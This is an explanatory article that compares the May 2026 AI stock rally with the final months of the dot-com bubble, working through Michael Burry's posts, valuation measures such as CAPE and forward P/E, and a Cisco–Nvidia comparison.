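# How the May 2026 AI stock market compares with the final months of the 1999–2000 dot-com bubble

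## What Michael Burry said in May 2026, and the two markets he compared

In May 2026, as enthusiasm for artificial intelligence drove the US stock market to record highs, the American investor Michael Burry compared the market with the last months of the dot-com bubble. That bubble was a boom in internet, computer and telecommunications shares in the late 1990s. It peaked in March 2000, and many of those shares lost most of their value over the next two and a half years. Burry's comparison contains two claims that people often treat as one: that the 2026 market was a bubble, and that the bubble was about to end.

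Burry became famous for betting against US home loans before the housing market collapsed in 2008, a story Michael Lewis told in the book *The Big Short*. In November 2025 he deregistered his investment firm, Scion Asset Management (Fortune, 2025), and then opened a paid newsletter called Cassandra Unchained (Rim, *Michael Burry launches paywalled Substack after de-registering his hedge fund*).

### Shares, indexes and ratios

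A share, or stock, is a slice of a company's ownership. The price of one share times the number of shares gives the company's market value, so a company with a billion shares at $50 each has a market value of $50 billion. Earnings are profits, or what remains of sales after costs and taxes. The price-earnings ratio, or P/E, divides the share price by the earnings per share. If this company earned $2 a share over the past twelve months, its trailing P/E is 25, and a buyer pays $25 for each dollar of yearly profit. If analysts expect $2.50 over the next twelve months, its forward P/E is 20. Buyers who pay a high ratio are not necessarily making a mistake, since a company's current profits are worth more if they will grow quickly.

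The price-to-sales ratio divides a company's market value by its revenue instead of its profit. Investors often use it for young companies that aren't yet profitable. It is cruder than the price-to-earnings ratio because a dollar of sales leaves far more profit at a software company than at a grocer.

A stock index tracks many shares with one number. The S&P 500 covers about 500 large US companies and weights each by its market value, so if a company that makes up 8% of the index rises 10%, the whole index rises 0.8%. The Nasdaq Composite covers all the stocks on the Nasdaq exchange, while the Nasdaq-100 covers the exchange's 100 largest non-financial companies. In newspapers, "the Nasdaq" usually means the Composite, but Burry mostly writes about the Nasdaq-100. The Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, or SOX, follows 30 US-listed chip companies, including Nvidia, the leading seller of AI chips.

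### Burry's posts, 5 to 18 May

Most of Burry's best-known lines from May 2026 are behind his newsletter's paywall. Journalists, mainly at CNBC and Business Insider, reported them publicly, and other outlets repeated those reports.

The 5 May post is partly free, so these quotations come directly from it. In *Trading Post Tuesday May 5, 2026*, Burry (2026) noted that the S&P 500 and the Nasdaq-100 had closed at record highs, and that the Nasdaq-100 was at "an all-time high Price to Sales ratio of 6.73". He found this remarkable because subscription software companies, which usually have the highest such ratios, were "down and out". Other companies in the index must have pushed the ratio up.

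On Friday 8 May, Burry took a long drive with the radio on and afterwards wrote a post about the stock market, according to the Miami Herald's *Michael Burry has a blunt message on the stock market for 2026* (2026). Business Today's *Meet Michael Burry* (2026), which takes its quotations from CNBC, quotes him as writing that stocks "are not up or down because of jobs or consumer sentiment" and "are going straight up because they have been going straight up." He attributed the rise to "a two letter thesis that everyone thinks they understand" and ended by writing, "Feeling like the last months of the 1999-2000 bubble." He also compared the recent climb of the SOX with its climb before March 2000.

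Those sentences are the same in each report, but the wording of the line about the radio is less certain. After "Absolutely non-stop AI", Business Today has "Nobody is talking about anything else all day", while the Miami Herald has "No one is discussing anything else throughout the day". At least one of these quotations is a paraphrase.

The next post, *Short Thoughts May 10, 2026*, is dated 11 May. In the free part, Burry (2026) concedes that he has become "the boy who cried wolf". He lists the crashes he believes he called correctly and blames other calls on reporters who, he says, misread his regulatory filings. He then adds, "Today however, I am telling."

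Burry's remarks are behind a paywall. The fullest account is Business Insider's, which survives in a copy, Sarkariforms' *'The market has jumped the shark'*. "I am calling something," Burry wrote, referring to a "complete reversal" of the Nasdaq-100. He said the market had "jumped the shark", a television phrase for an absurd stunt that shows a series is past its best. He included charts of the 1929 and 2000 peaks with the label "You are here". He named the conflict with Iran, the price of oil and trouble in private credit (lending by investment funds instead of banks) as possible triggers.

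According to Finance News Network's *Big Short Investor Flags Market Reversal*, Burry said in that post that the Nasdaq-100 had risen 27% since late March, and he attributed nearly all of the gain to a small group of chip and memory stocks. He also argued that the index's reported P/E of 30 understated the true figure. Moneywise's *'The market has jumped the shark'* reports his related complaint that technology companies overstate their earnings by leaving out the cost of paying staff in shares.

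Market Briefs' *Michael Burry Is Shorting AI Stocks But Tells Investors To Stay Out* (2026) quotes him advising investors to "reduce positions almost entirely" in any stock going parabolic, meaning one whose price climbs ever more steeply. Burry was betting on a fall himself but told most readers not to try. He was less definite about timing than the headlines suggested. Jain (2026), in *Michael Burry Warns Of A Complete Reversal Of Nasdaq 100*, quotes him describing "the scene of the bloody car crash, minutes before it happens". Yet Market Briefs reports that he also thought the rally could continue for a week, a month, three months or a year, and a year is longer than "the last months" implies.

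On Monday 18 May, Burry compared AI's share of venture capital (investment in young private companies) and of corporate borrowing with the shares that internet and telecommunications companies had taken around 2000. He concluded, "It is just an asset bubble, plain and simple." The date comes from *Michael Burry Warns Of AI Debt Frenzy* (Jain, 2026), and TelecomLive's *America's biggest investor Michael Burry says* cites Business Insider as the source of the quotation.

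In the press account *'Big Short' Michael Burry*, Burry answers the common objection that today's AI companies make money and the dot-coms did not. He said that telecommunications and cable companies were the great cash producers of the 1990s and were part of that bubble too. He added that the companies losing the most money today have not yet gone public. He also granted that "History is not a perfect guide".

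Burry had already drawn the dot-com comparison in November 2025, when he likened Nvidia to Cisco, which sold equipment for the internet build-out of the 1990s (Rogelberg, 2025, *'Big Short' investor Michael Burry warns Nvidia is the Cisco equivalent*). That comparison was about Nvidia's role in the boom, and his posts of 8 and 11 May added a claim about the boom's timing.

### The boom and bust of 1999–2002

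The Nasdaq Composite rose 86% in 1999, from about 2,193 to about 4,069. It rose another 24% in the first ten weeks of 2000, reaching its peak close of 5,048.62 on 10 March. Burry gave no starting date for "the last months", but a workable reading is 1 October 1999 to 10 March 2000, a little over five months.

The Composite fell quickly at first, losing about a third of its value by 14 April 2000. It recovered part of that loss over the summer, fell again in the autumn and finished the year down 39%. The US economy went into recession in March 2001. The index reached its low of 1,114.11 on 9 October 2002. JBizNews' *Michael Burry Warns of Stock Crash* (2026) puts the loss from the peak at nearly 78%. An index has to rise more than fourfold to recover from a fall of that size, and the Composite did not close above its old peak until April 2015. The S&P 500, which held many companies outside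 technology, lost about half its value between March 2000 and October 2002.

An investor who recognised the bubble a year before its peak and sold in March 1999, with the Composite near 2,400, missed a doubling of the index. That investor still came out far ahead of anyone who held on until October 2002. An investor can therefore be right that a market is a bubble and still be badly wrong about when it will end.

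### The market on 8 May 2026

On the day of Burry's post, the S&P 500 closed at 7,398.93 and the Nasdaq Composite at 26,247.08, both records, according to the Reuters story *S&P 500 and Nasdaq notch records, boosted by AI and earnings optimism* (Miami Herald, 2026). Both indexes had risen for six weeks in a row, their longest run since October 2024. Since the start of the year, the S&P 500 had gained 8% and the Nasdaq Composite 13%.

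Those gains are good but much smaller than those of 1999. The steep rise was in chip stocks, with the SOX up about 65% since January, mostly after the end of March. The strength of Burry's comparison therefore depends heavily on the index. He used the SOX on 8 May and the Nasdaq-100 three days later. Of the three indexes, the comparison is weakest for the Composite, the usual measure of the dot-com years.

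The records came during a war. On 5 May the United States had announced the end of its offensive operations against Iran, but by 8 May the two sides were attacking each other again in the Gulf. Brent crude, the international oil benchmark, rose above $100 a barrel as hopes faded for a gradual reopening of the Strait of Hormuz, a main route for oil and gas tankers. But company profits were growing quickly, and a report that morning showed more hiring in April than forecasters had expected.

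Interest rates differed too. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, raised its main rate four times between June 1999 and February 2000, to 5.75%. In May 2026 that rate was between 3.50% and 3.75%, and traders expected it to stay there for the rest of the year.

### Two meanings of "bubble"

One definition of a bubble, from the University of Pennsylvania's news site Penn Today, is a rise in prices far above what the assets are worth. Applying it requires an estimate of that worth, which for a share depends on profits many years ahead. Careful people can therefore disagree about whether a given price is a bubble, and for AI companies the range of defensible estimates is very wide.

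Under the other definition, a bubble is a market in which people buy because they expect to sell at a higher price, and care little about what the companies earn in the meantime. Each price rise attracts new buyers, whose purchases push prices up again. This stops when there are too few new buyers, which can happen without any bad news.

Burry's phrase "going straight up because they have been going straight up" implies the second definition, since it attributes present gains to past gains and mentions no estimate of value. His price-to-sales figure of 6.73 fits the first. The two kinds of bubble often occur together, but evidence for one is not automatically evidence for the other. Investors who overestimate AI profits and plan to hold their shares for twenty years would push prices too high without any thought of resale.

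### The argument in numbered premises

Put together from the posts of 5 to 18 May, Burry's case has seven premises.

1. **Valuations are high.** Burry stated this on 5 May, using price-to-sales. Journalists added a longer-run measure, Robert Shiller's ratio of price to ten years of average earnings, which Tully (2026) discusses in *Michael Burry, Paul Tudor Jones, and a Nobel-winner all see the same*.
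2. **Prices have run ahead of earnings.** Burry argued that the reported P/E of the Nasdaq-100 is too low. Tully supplied a different argument, that profits are unusually high and will fall back.
3. **The rise has been vertical.** This is Burry's own premise and the centre of the posts of 8 and 11 May.
4. **The market is narrow.** Burry said that chip and memory stocks had done nearly all the work, and on 18 May that investors were neglecting other companies as they had in 1999.
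5. **The public is eager.** Burry stated this only loosely. His evidence was talk on the radio, a thesis "everyone" believes in, and a few young traders who had got rich with borrowed money. None of it measures how much ordinary people were buying.
6. **Money is easy to raise.** Burry made this case on 18 May, with figures for venture capital and debt that came partly from Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo.
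7. **Stocks ignore economic data.** Burry asserted this on 8 May. CNBC supplied the illustration: the S&P 500 hit a record on the day a survey of consumer sentiment fell to its lowest reading ever.

From these he drew two conclusions: that the market is a bubble, and that the bubble is in its last months.

The premises support the first conclusion in different ways. High valuations and inflated earnings help show whether prices exceed value. A vertical rise, an eager public and indifference to data help show whether people are buying in order to resell. A narrow market and easy money are consistent with either kind of bubble, but also with a real boom in one industry.

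Even if all seven premises are true, they support the second conclusion, about when the rally will end, only if such conditions appear shortly before a peak and not a year or two earlier. Burry's evidence for this was a resemblance between charts. The hedge fund manager Paul Tudor Jones told CNBC the same week that he also saw a resemblance to 1999, but thought the rally had another year or two to run.

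## Valuations in early 2000 and May 2026

US shares were very expensive in May 2026, but by most measures they were cheaper than at the height of the dot-com bubble. CAPE, which compares prices with the past ten years of profits, was about nine-tenths of its record. The S&P 500's forward P/E was about five-sixths of its March 2000 level, and shares were far cheaper relative to government bonds than they were then. The exception was the Nasdaq-100's price-to-sales ratio, the measure Burry chose, which was at a record high.

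### CAPE

CAPE is short for cyclically adjusted price-earnings ratio. The Yale economist Robert Shiller, a Nobel laureate, developed it to correct a flaw in the ordinary P/E. Profits collapse in recessions and surge in booms, so the ordinary P/E can make shares look dear at the bottom of a slump and cheap at the top of a boom. CAPE replaces one year's earnings with a ten-year average:

CAPE = index level ÷ average yearly earnings per share over the past ten years, with both adjusted for inflation

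Suppose an index stands at 1,000 and its companies have earned $40 a share, after inflation, in each of the past ten years. Its P/E and its CAPE are both 25. Then earnings rise by half, to $60 a share, while the index stays at 1,000. The P/E drops to 16.7, which makes shares look cheap. But nine of the ten years in the CAPE average are still at $40, so the average rises only to $42 and CAPE falls to 23.8.

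Now suppose that investors respond to the higher profits by bidding the index up by half as well, to 1,500. The P/E is 25 again, while CAPE is 35.7. If profits fall back to $40 the next year, the P/E rises to 37.5 and the buyers have overpaid. If profits stay at $60 for good, the buyers paid no more for each dollar of profit than before the boom, but CAPE will take most of a decade to return to 25. So how worrying a high CAPE is after a profit boom depends on whether the profits last.

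Shiller's series starts in 1881 and has averaged about 17. *150 Years of Market History Predicts Trump's Bull Market Is Almost Over* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) gives values of 32.6 for October 1929 and 44.19 for the peak in late 1999. Tully reported in Fortune that it was 40.3 on 11 May 2026.

Other published figures for that month are slightly higher. Multpl's *Shiller PE Ratio* (2026) listed 41.06 on 1 May, and 24/7 Wall St. reported 41.35 on 20 May. Shiller uses each month's average share price and estimates monthly earnings by interpolating between quarterly totals (DataHub, 2026). Daily figures have to combine the latest price with an estimate of recent earnings, which probably explains the gap. By these figures, CAPE in May 2026 was 91% to 94% of its peak.

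### Forward P/E

The forward P/E uses expected earnings because a buyer gets a share of future profits, not past ones. J.P. Morgan Asset Management's *Guide to the Markets* (2026) gives a ratio of 25.2 for 24 March 2000, the day the S&P 500 peaked. FactSet's weekly *Earnings Insight* (Butters, 2026) gives 21.0 for 8 May 2026. If forecast earnings had stayed the same, the index would have had to rise another 20% to match the March 2000 ratio.

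The size of that gap depends partly on the data source. Using figures from the research firm Yardeni, the economics blog Econbrowser reported in *SP500 CAPE at 40* (2026) that the forward P/E was 22 in January 2026, compared with a dot-com peak of 24. Even on FactSet's figures, the ratio was well above its ten-year average of 18.9, and it was rising. Butters found that the index rose 12.4% between 31 March and early May, while forecast earnings rose only 5.4%.

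The forward P/E can mislead because it relies on analysts' forecasts, which tend to be most optimistic at the height of a boom. If earnings turned out a sixth lower than analysts expected in May 2026, buyers would in effect have paid the March 2000 multiple. (Buyers in March 2000 also paid a higher multiple than forecasts implied, since profits fell in the recession that followed.) Forecasts affect the ratio most for companies that analysts expect to grow fast, such as Nvidia. *The Scene of the Bloody Car Crash, Minutes Before It Happens* (Phillips, 2026) put Nvidia at 43 times trailing earnings but only 24 times forward earnings.

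The contrast with 2000 is greater for technology shares alone. At the dot-com peak they traded at a large premium to the rest of the market. On 31 March 2026, according to J.P. Morgan Asset Management, the technology sector's forward P/E was 20.0, almost the same as the S&P 500's 19.7, and chip companies were at 18.0. Those figures understate May valuations because they predate most of the spring rally in chip stocks. But on 8 May technology was still below consumer discretionary, which includes Amazon and carmakers and was the most expensive sector in Butters's report at 27.6.

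### Price-to-sales

Sales swing less than profits and are harder to inflate through accounting choices. A high price-to-sales ratio can therefore show that shares are expensive even when a temporary surge in profits makes them look cheap. If Burry's figure of 6.73 for the Nasdaq-100 was a record, the index's ratio was lower than that throughout the dot-com bubble.

The price-to-sales ratio doesn't account for profit margins. Dividing it by the P/E gives the margin. With the Nasdaq-100's reported P/E of 30, which Burry thought was too low, a price-to-sales ratio of 6.73 implies that its companies kept about 22 cents of each dollar of sales as profit. If they had kept only 10 cents, the same ratio would have meant a P/E of 67. Many internet companies in 2000 made no profit. A record price-to-sales ratio can mean that investors are paying more for each dollar of profit than ever before, or that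 companies are making more profit from each dollar of sales. In May 2026 margins were also at a record, at least for the S&P 500, so the ratio alone is weak evidence that the Nasdaq-100 was more overpriced than in 2000.

### Earnings yield minus bond yield

Yield gap = forward earnings per share ÷ index level − yield on ten-year Treasury bonds

The earnings yield is earnings divided by price, the inverse of the P/E. A forward P/E of 21.0 is an earnings yield of 4.8%, or $4.80 of expected profit for every $100 of shares. The gap between this yield and the yield on Treasury bonds, which are loans to the US government, is a rough guide to how much extra return shares offer for their extra risk. Investors often call this comparison the Fed model, but FA Magazine's *Low Yields And Valuations* points out that the Federal Reserve neither owns it nor relies on it.

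On 24 March 2000 the earnings yield on shares was 4.0%, 2.2 percentage points below the ten-year Treasury yield of 6.2% given by J.P. Morgan Asset Management. In May 2026 the Treasury yield was in what Tully called the "mid-4% range". If it was 4.5%, shares yielded about 0.3 points more than bonds.

The basic flaw in this comparison is that company profits tend to rise with inflation, while the interest on an ordinary bond is fixed. Shiller's version, the excess CAPE yield, avoids the problem by subtracting the inflation-adjusted bond yield. It also uses ten years of past earnings instead of a forecast. GuruFocus' *Shiller PE* (2026) put the yield at 1.49% on 15 April 2026, and the rise in share prices between then and 8 May would have lowered it slightly. The long-term average is 4.61%, according to YCharts' *S&P 500 Shiller Excess CAPE Yield* (2025).

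In early 2000 the excess CAPE yield was negative. The San Francisco Fed's *Stock Market Valuation and the Macroeconomy* gives a peak quarterly CAPE of 43 for that year, or an earnings yield of 2.3%. Econbrowser estimates that the inflation-adjusted Treasury yield just before 2000 was about 1.8 percentage points higher than in early 2026, which puts it at roughly 3% to 3.6%. Subtracting this from the earnings yield gives an excess yield of around −1%. In 2026 the excess yield was much lower than usual but still positive.

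### The figures side by side

The yield gaps and the estimate for early 2000 are calculations from the sources listed.

| Measure | Dot-com peak | Spring 2026 | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAPE, S&P 500 | 44.19 (late 1999) | 40.3 (11 May) | 24/7 Wall St.; Tully |
| Forward P/E, S&P 500 | 25.2 (24 March 2000) | 21.0 (8 May) | J.P. Morgan Asset Management; Butters |
| Price-to-sales, Nasdaq-100 | Below 6.73 | 6.73 (5 May) | Burry |
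| Ten-year Treasury yield | 6.2% (24 March 2000) | About 4.5% (mid-May) | J.P. Morgan Asset Management; Tully |
| Forward earnings yield minus Treasury yield | −2.2 points (24 March 2000) | About +0.3 points (May) | J.P. Morgan Asset Management; Butters; Tully |
| Excess CAPE yield | About −1% (early 2000) | 1.49% (15 April) | San Francisco Fed; Econbrowser; GuruFocus |

### Why the measures give different answers

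CAPE and the forward P/E of the S&P 500 divide the same share prices by different measures of earnings. In early 2000, CAPE was 43 and the forward P/E was 25.2, implying that analysts expected the coming year's earnings to be about 1.7 times the average of the previous ten years. In May 2026 they expected about 1.9 times. The 2026 market looks closer to 2000 on CAPE than on the forward P/E because profits had risen further above their past average, and a recent rise has little effect on the ten-year average that CAPE uses.

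Tully thinks that is right. He notes that profits were at a record share of national income and argues that they have always fallen from such levels. If he is right, CAPE is the better measure, and stocks in May 2026 were nearly as expensive as at the dot-com peak. The forward P/E is better if AI and the dominance of a few large companies have raised profits permanently, in which case valuations were still some way below that peak.

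An investor who sold shares to buy bonds in March 2000 could lock in 6.2% a year for ten years, compared with about 4.5% in May 2026. Lower bond yields make a given P/E easier to justify if they last and don't simply reflect slower growth, which would also hurt profits.

### The case against CAPE

Most objections to CAPE concern comparisons with its long-run average of 17, which includes data from the era of railways and steel. These objections are weaker against a comparison with 2000, because many of the changes critics cite were already under way by then.

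Jeremy Siegel, a finance professor at the University of Pennsylvania, objected in *The Shiller CAPE Ratio* (2016) that changes in accounting rules since 1990 had made reported earnings fall much further in recessions than before. The enormous losses of 2008 and 2009 then pulled down the ten-year average of earnings and pushed CAPE up. That was a good point in 2016, but by May 2026 the ten-year window started in 2016 and no longer included those losses.

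Siegel proposed using profits from the US national accounts instead. Advisor Perspectives' *CAPE Fear* (2018) defends Shiller's ratio, and the version in FA Magazine objects that national-accounts profits cover private companies as well as listed ones. They also aren't adjusted for new share issues, which reduce existing shareholders' portion of the total.

The mix of industries has also changed, and this argument is stronger in 2026. Under US accounting rules, companies spread the cost of a factory over many years but deduct research spending immediately. An index full of technology companies therefore shows lower profits than an index of manufacturers, even if the underlying businesses are equally profitable. Dino Palazzo, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, attributes CAPE's false alarms since the 1990s to this rule and to irregular write-downs. According to The Capital Spectator's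 *Research Review* (2026), Palazzo found that a version of CAPE without these distortions again predicts returns well.

*Valuation Measure of the Stock Market using Stochastic Volatility and Stock Earnings* (2025) argues that share buybacks have raised CAPE without making shares overpriced. This objection to CAPE is popular but probably minor. When a company uses its profits to buy back its own shares, the same profits are divided among fewer shares, so earnings per share grow and past earnings per share look low beside the current price.

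Buybacks appear to raise the CAPE only slightly. A company with flat profits that retires 2% of its shares every year and trades at a P/E of 25 has a CAPE of about 27. But companies also issue shares, often to pay their staff, and J.P. Morgan Asset Management calculates that falling share counts added only 0.2 percentage points a year to growth in S&P 500 earnings per share between 2001 and 2025. At that rate, falling share counts raise the CAPE by less than 1%.

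Shiller's total-return CAPE, which *A New Stock Market Valuation Measure with Applications to Retirement Planning* (2019) also uses, treats dividends as if investors had reinvested them in the index, so it is unaffected by whether a company pays dividends or buys back shares. His excess CAPE yield addresses the complaint that CAPE ignores interest rates. Shiller's slides for the talk *Are Stocks Too High?* (Jacobs Levy Center, 2018) plot CAPE beside an ordinary P/E, which some critics say would do just as well. The peaks of 1929 and 2000 stand out on the CAPE chart but are hard to find on the P/E chart.

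A newer argument links higher valuations to companies reinvesting less of their profits. Atkeson, Heathcote and Perri (2026), in *A Macroeconomic Perspective on Stock Market Valuation Ratios*, note that US valuations have been above their old norms for 25 to 30 years, a period in which workers' share of corporate output fell and companies invested relatively little. A company that reinvests less can pay out more of its earnings, which makes each dollar of earnings worth more to shareholders. Horwich (2026), in the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis article *From price-to-earnings to "free cash flow"*, explains that the cash available to investors has surged along with share prices, so stocks look less overpriced.

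This may well explain why CAPE stayed high for so long. It fits the AI boom less well, because the companies at its centre are investing enormous sums. According to J.P. Morgan Asset Management, capital spending by five of the largest cloud companies was $241 billion in 2024 and is expected to reach $677 billion in 2026.

Palazzo's paper and the Minneapolis article, both research from within the Federal Reserve System, tend to make US shares look less overpriced than CAPE alone would suggest. But the fund manager Vanguard (2026), which compares prices with its own estimate of fair value, placed US shares at the 99th percentile at the end of both March and June 2026.

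### What CAPE can and cannot say about timing

Tully reports that before 2026, CAPE had been above 40 only from January 1999 to September 2000. That period began 14 months before the Nasdaq Composite peaked and ended six months after. The Composite rose about 130% between the end of 1998 and its peak. CAPE peaked in late 1999, a few months before share prices did. An investor who knew only that CAPE was above 40 couldn't have told whether the final surge was starting or ending, or whether the crash had already begun.

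Lower CAPE readings have been no better as signals. In June 2017 a few Federal Reserve policymakers considered share prices high, according to minutes cited by the San Francisco Fed, and CAPE was about 30 soon afterwards. It reached 35 in January 2021. US shares then gained almost 49% after inflation by November 2025, according to the fund manager Dimensional's *inCAPEable*. The one apparent success was the reading of 38.6 in December 2021, which preceded a 21% fall in the S&P 500 in the first half of 2022. But by the end of March 2026 the index was 36% above its January 2022 peak.

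Shiller uses CAPE to forecast returns over ten years, based on how shares performed in the decade after each past level of the ratio. He doesn't claim that it can time the market. Shiller and Black (2026), in *Quarterly Review and Outlook Using the CAPE Ratio*, started from a CAPE of 39.9, almost the same as in May, and forecast a return of 1.3% a year before inflation. That would turn $10,000 into about $11,400 by 2036, much less than Treasury bonds would pay.

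The forecast's 95% range is very wide, from −7.9% to 10.5% a year, so the $10,000 could become anything from $4,400 to $27,100. The forecast also changes quickly. In Shiller and Black's next quarterly review, after share prices had fallen during the Iran war, CAPE was 36.5 and the forecast return was 3.2%.

Researchers disagree about how much to trust even the ten-year forecasts. Siegel found that CAPE explained about 35% of the variation in inflation-adjusted ten-year returns. LeCompte's *CAPE Ratio (P/E10) Based on Index Component CAPEs* describes a version built from the CAPEs of individual companies, which predicted returns between 1974 and 2024 better than the ordinary ratio did.

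Dimensional argues that such statistics rest on less evidence than they seem to. Ten-year returns starting in consecutive months share 119 of their 120 months, and 145 years of data contain only 14 separate decades. Most readings above 35 before the 2020s came from 1999 to 2001, so the evidence on what follows a CAPE that high comes, in effect, from a single bubble. CAPE was also well above its long-run average at the start of the decade to March 2026, yet the S&P 500 returned 14.2% a year over that decade, according to J.P. Morgan Asset Management.

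The long-run warning was correct for at least the dot-com bubble. Tully notes that the S&P 500 didn't regain its September 2000 level until February 2013. For Burry's claim about the last months, the 14 months between CAPE reaching about 40 and the Nasdaq's peak matter more. In the AI boom, CAPE first reached about 40 in late November 2025, so the same interval would put the peak in January 2027. One earlier case is no basis for a timetable, but a CAPE of 40 in May 2026 was as consistent with another eight months of rising prices as with an immediate crash.

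## Prices, earnings and whether the earnings would last

A share's price equals its earnings per share times the multiple that investors pay for those earnings. Any change in price therefore splits into two parts:

1 + price change = (1 + earnings growth) × (1 + change in the multiple)

Prices run ahead of earnings when the price-to-earnings multiple rises. If a share price rises 50% while earnings rise 20%, the multiple rises 25%, because 1.2 × 1.25 = 1.5. A share price can double in a year without running ahead of earnings if earnings also double.

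### How much of each rise came from earnings

The earnings figure for 1999 is rough. *Was There a Nasdaq Bubble in the Late 1990s?* (Pastor and Veronesi, 2004) quotes a Wall Street strategist who said in December 1999 that technology earnings were growing 24%. The Nasdaq Composite rose 86% that year, so if earnings for the whole index also grew 24%, its price-earnings ratio rose by half.

FactSet's figures show how much of the S&P 500's price change since the end of March 2026 came from earnings and how much from a change in the P/E ratio. The same split for the year to date is rougher because it compares a forward P/E of 22 in January with one of 21 in May from a different data provider. Phillips put Nvidia's one-year return at about 81% in mid-May, and Nvidia reported earnings of $4.90 a share for its latest financial year, up from $2.94.

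| | Price | Earnings | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nasdaq Composite, 1999 | +86% | +24% | +50% |
| S&P 500, January to 8 May 2026 | +8% | About +13% (forecast) | About −5% |
| S&P 500, 31 March to early May 2026 | +12.4% | +5.4% (forecast) | +6.6% |
| Nvidia, year to mid-May 2026 | +81% | +67% | +9% |

Most of the 1999 rise came from investors paying more for each dollar of earnings. Over the first four months of 2026, growth in expected earnings accounted for all of the S&P 500's gain. But the rally that prompted Burry's posts began at the end of March, and more than half of it came from a higher price-to-earnings multiple.

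Chip companies' forward P/E was 18.0 at the end of March and probably rose further. Miami Herald's *Michael Burry warns AI stocks may be nearing a painful turn* reported that by early July one of Burry's charts showed the SOX chip index near the top of its 15-year range on that measure. Intel was an extreme case. Malik (2026), in *INTC Stock Is Up Over 190% YTD*, reported that its shares had risen 193% since January, although its latest quarterly revenue was up only 7% and its contract manufacturing business had lost $2.4 billion in the quarter. Analysts' average price target was 27% below the share price.

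For the market as a whole, though, earnings are the best evidence against the dot-com analogy. First-quarter profits at S&P 500 companies were on course to rise almost 29% from a year earlier, according to LSEG figures in the Miami Herald, and AI companies supplied much of the growth. Of the 440 companies that had reported by 8 May, 83% had beaten analysts' forecasts, compared with a long-run average of about 67%.

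### Cisco in March 2000 and Nvidia in May 2026

The most specific part of Burry's case is his comparison of Nvidia with Cisco, which made the routers and switches that carried internet traffic. On 10 March 2000 Cisco had a market value of $456 billion. It reported a profit of $3.91 billion for the financial year to July 2000, excluding acquisition costs and other items it considered exceptional (Cisco 2001). Investors were therefore paying about 117 times the profit for a year that still had more than four months to run. Nvidia's price-earnings ratios in mid-May 2026 were far lower, at 43 trailing and 24 forward.

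Cisco was growing more slowly than Nvidia, so growth doesn't explain the difference. Cisco (2000) reported a 53% rise in quarterly sales in its last results before the peak. Nvidia's sales had grown 73% in the last quarter it reported before Burry's May posts, and on 20 May NVIDIA (2026) reported growth of 85% for the following quarter.

| | Cisco, 10 March 2000 | Nvidia, mid-May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
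| Market value | $456 billion | $5.45 trillion |
| Growth in latest quarterly sales | 53% | 73% |
| Price-earnings ratio | About 117 | 43 trailing, 24 forward |
| Price-to-sales ratio | About 24 | 23 |
| Profit per dollar of sales | 21 cents | 56 cents |

Nvidia's price-to-sales ratio of 23 was almost the same as Cisco's. At Cisco's profit margin, Nvidia's P/E would have been about 111. Nvidia looked cheap beside Cisco because it kept far more of each dollar of sales as profit, so the comparison depends on whether customers will keep paying prices high enough to sustain that margin.

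Nvidia's headline profits for the quarter also need some adjustment. Net income of $58.3 billion included the effect of $15.9 billion in gains on its holdings in other companies. Nvidia's own adjusted figure, which excludes those gains, was $45.5 billion. The year-earlier quarter was unusually weak because US export rules had stopped sales of one chip to China, and Nvidia had taken a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and purchase obligations. Without that charge, operating profit would have grown about 105% rather than 147%.

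Burry's complaint about stock-based pay matters less for the reported figures, because Nvidia began deducting that cost from its adjusted profit in the same quarter and the amount was small, at $1.9 billion.

### The growth that internet share prices required

Cisco was profitable, but the 400 companies studied in Ofek and Richardson's *DotCom Mania* lost money as a group. All 400 were purely internet businesses, and together they made up 6% of the value of the US stock market in February 2000.

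A company that loses money has no meaningful P/E, so Ofek and Richardson assumed that internet companies already earned the same profit margins as older companies in the same business. The 50 online retailers, for example, had lost $3.6 billion on sales of $4.5 billion. At an ordinary retailer's margin of 1.9%, they would have earned $85 million, and their market value of $72.7 billion was 856 times that. The ratio for all 400 companies was 605.

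They then calculated how fast earnings would have to grow for that ratio to come down to a normal level without a loss to investors:

P/E today = P/E after T years × ((1 + g) ÷ (1 + r))^T

Here g is the yearly growth in earnings, r is the yearly return that investors require, and companies are assumed to reinvest all their earnings. For a price-earnings ratio of 605 to fall to 20 over ten years, (1 + g) ÷ (1 + r) has to be 1.406. Investors who wanted 16% a year, a plausible return for such risky shares, needed earnings to grow 63.1% a year for ten years. Ofek and Richardson cite research showing that only about 2% of companies between 1951 and 1998 managed even 31.3% a year over ten years.

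By the same formula, if investors require a 10% annual return and the P/E is 20 after ten years, Cisco's earnings had to grow about 31% a year for those ten years to justify its P/E of 117. Only the top 2% of companies achieved that rate. Nvidia's earnings had to grow about 19% a year to justify its trailing P/E of 43. To justify its forward P/E, they had to grow 12% a year from the following year's forecast level.

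In the *Journal of Finance* version of their paper, Ofek and Richardson (2003) focus on how such prices could persist. Betting against a share normally means borrowing it, selling it and buying it back later. They found that this was difficult for internet shares, so optimists set the price. In May 2026, Burry told readers that betting against Intel with put options was too expensive, and he bet against the chip fund SOXX instead.

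### The case that the Nasdaq was fairly priced

Pastor and Veronesi object that Ofek and Richardson treat future growth as a single known number. They argue that it is rational for investors to pay more when they are unsure about growth, because very high growth adds more to a share's value than very low growth takes away.

*This is How the AI Stock Boom Plays Out* (Advisor Perspectives, 2025) gives an example of how uncertainty about growth can raise a share's value. In the example, a share will pay a dividend of $1 next year, and investors require a return of 10% a year. If dividends are certain to grow 5% a year, the share is worth 1 ÷ (0.10 − 0.05), or $20. If growth is equally likely to be 1% or 9%, the average is still 5%, but the share is worth $11.11 in one case and $100 in the other, an average of $55.56.

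At the peak on 10 March 2000, Nasdaq companies had a market value of 8.55 times their book value (assets minus debts in their accounts). Their yearly profit was 10% of book value, so their combined P/E was about 86. Pastor and Veronesi's model can reproduce that valuation only if investors expected Nasdaq companies to earn 3 percentage points a year more on their book value than other companies for about 20 years, with a standard deviation of 3.4 points around that expectation. Investors must also have accepted a low premium of 3% a year for holding shares in general.

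The same assumptions imply that share prices would swing by about 47% a year, close to the actual swings at the time. Cisco's price also fits, with an expected advantage of 4 points for 15 years. The prices of Amazon and the travel site Priceline are harder to explain, since each requires an advantage of about 10 points.

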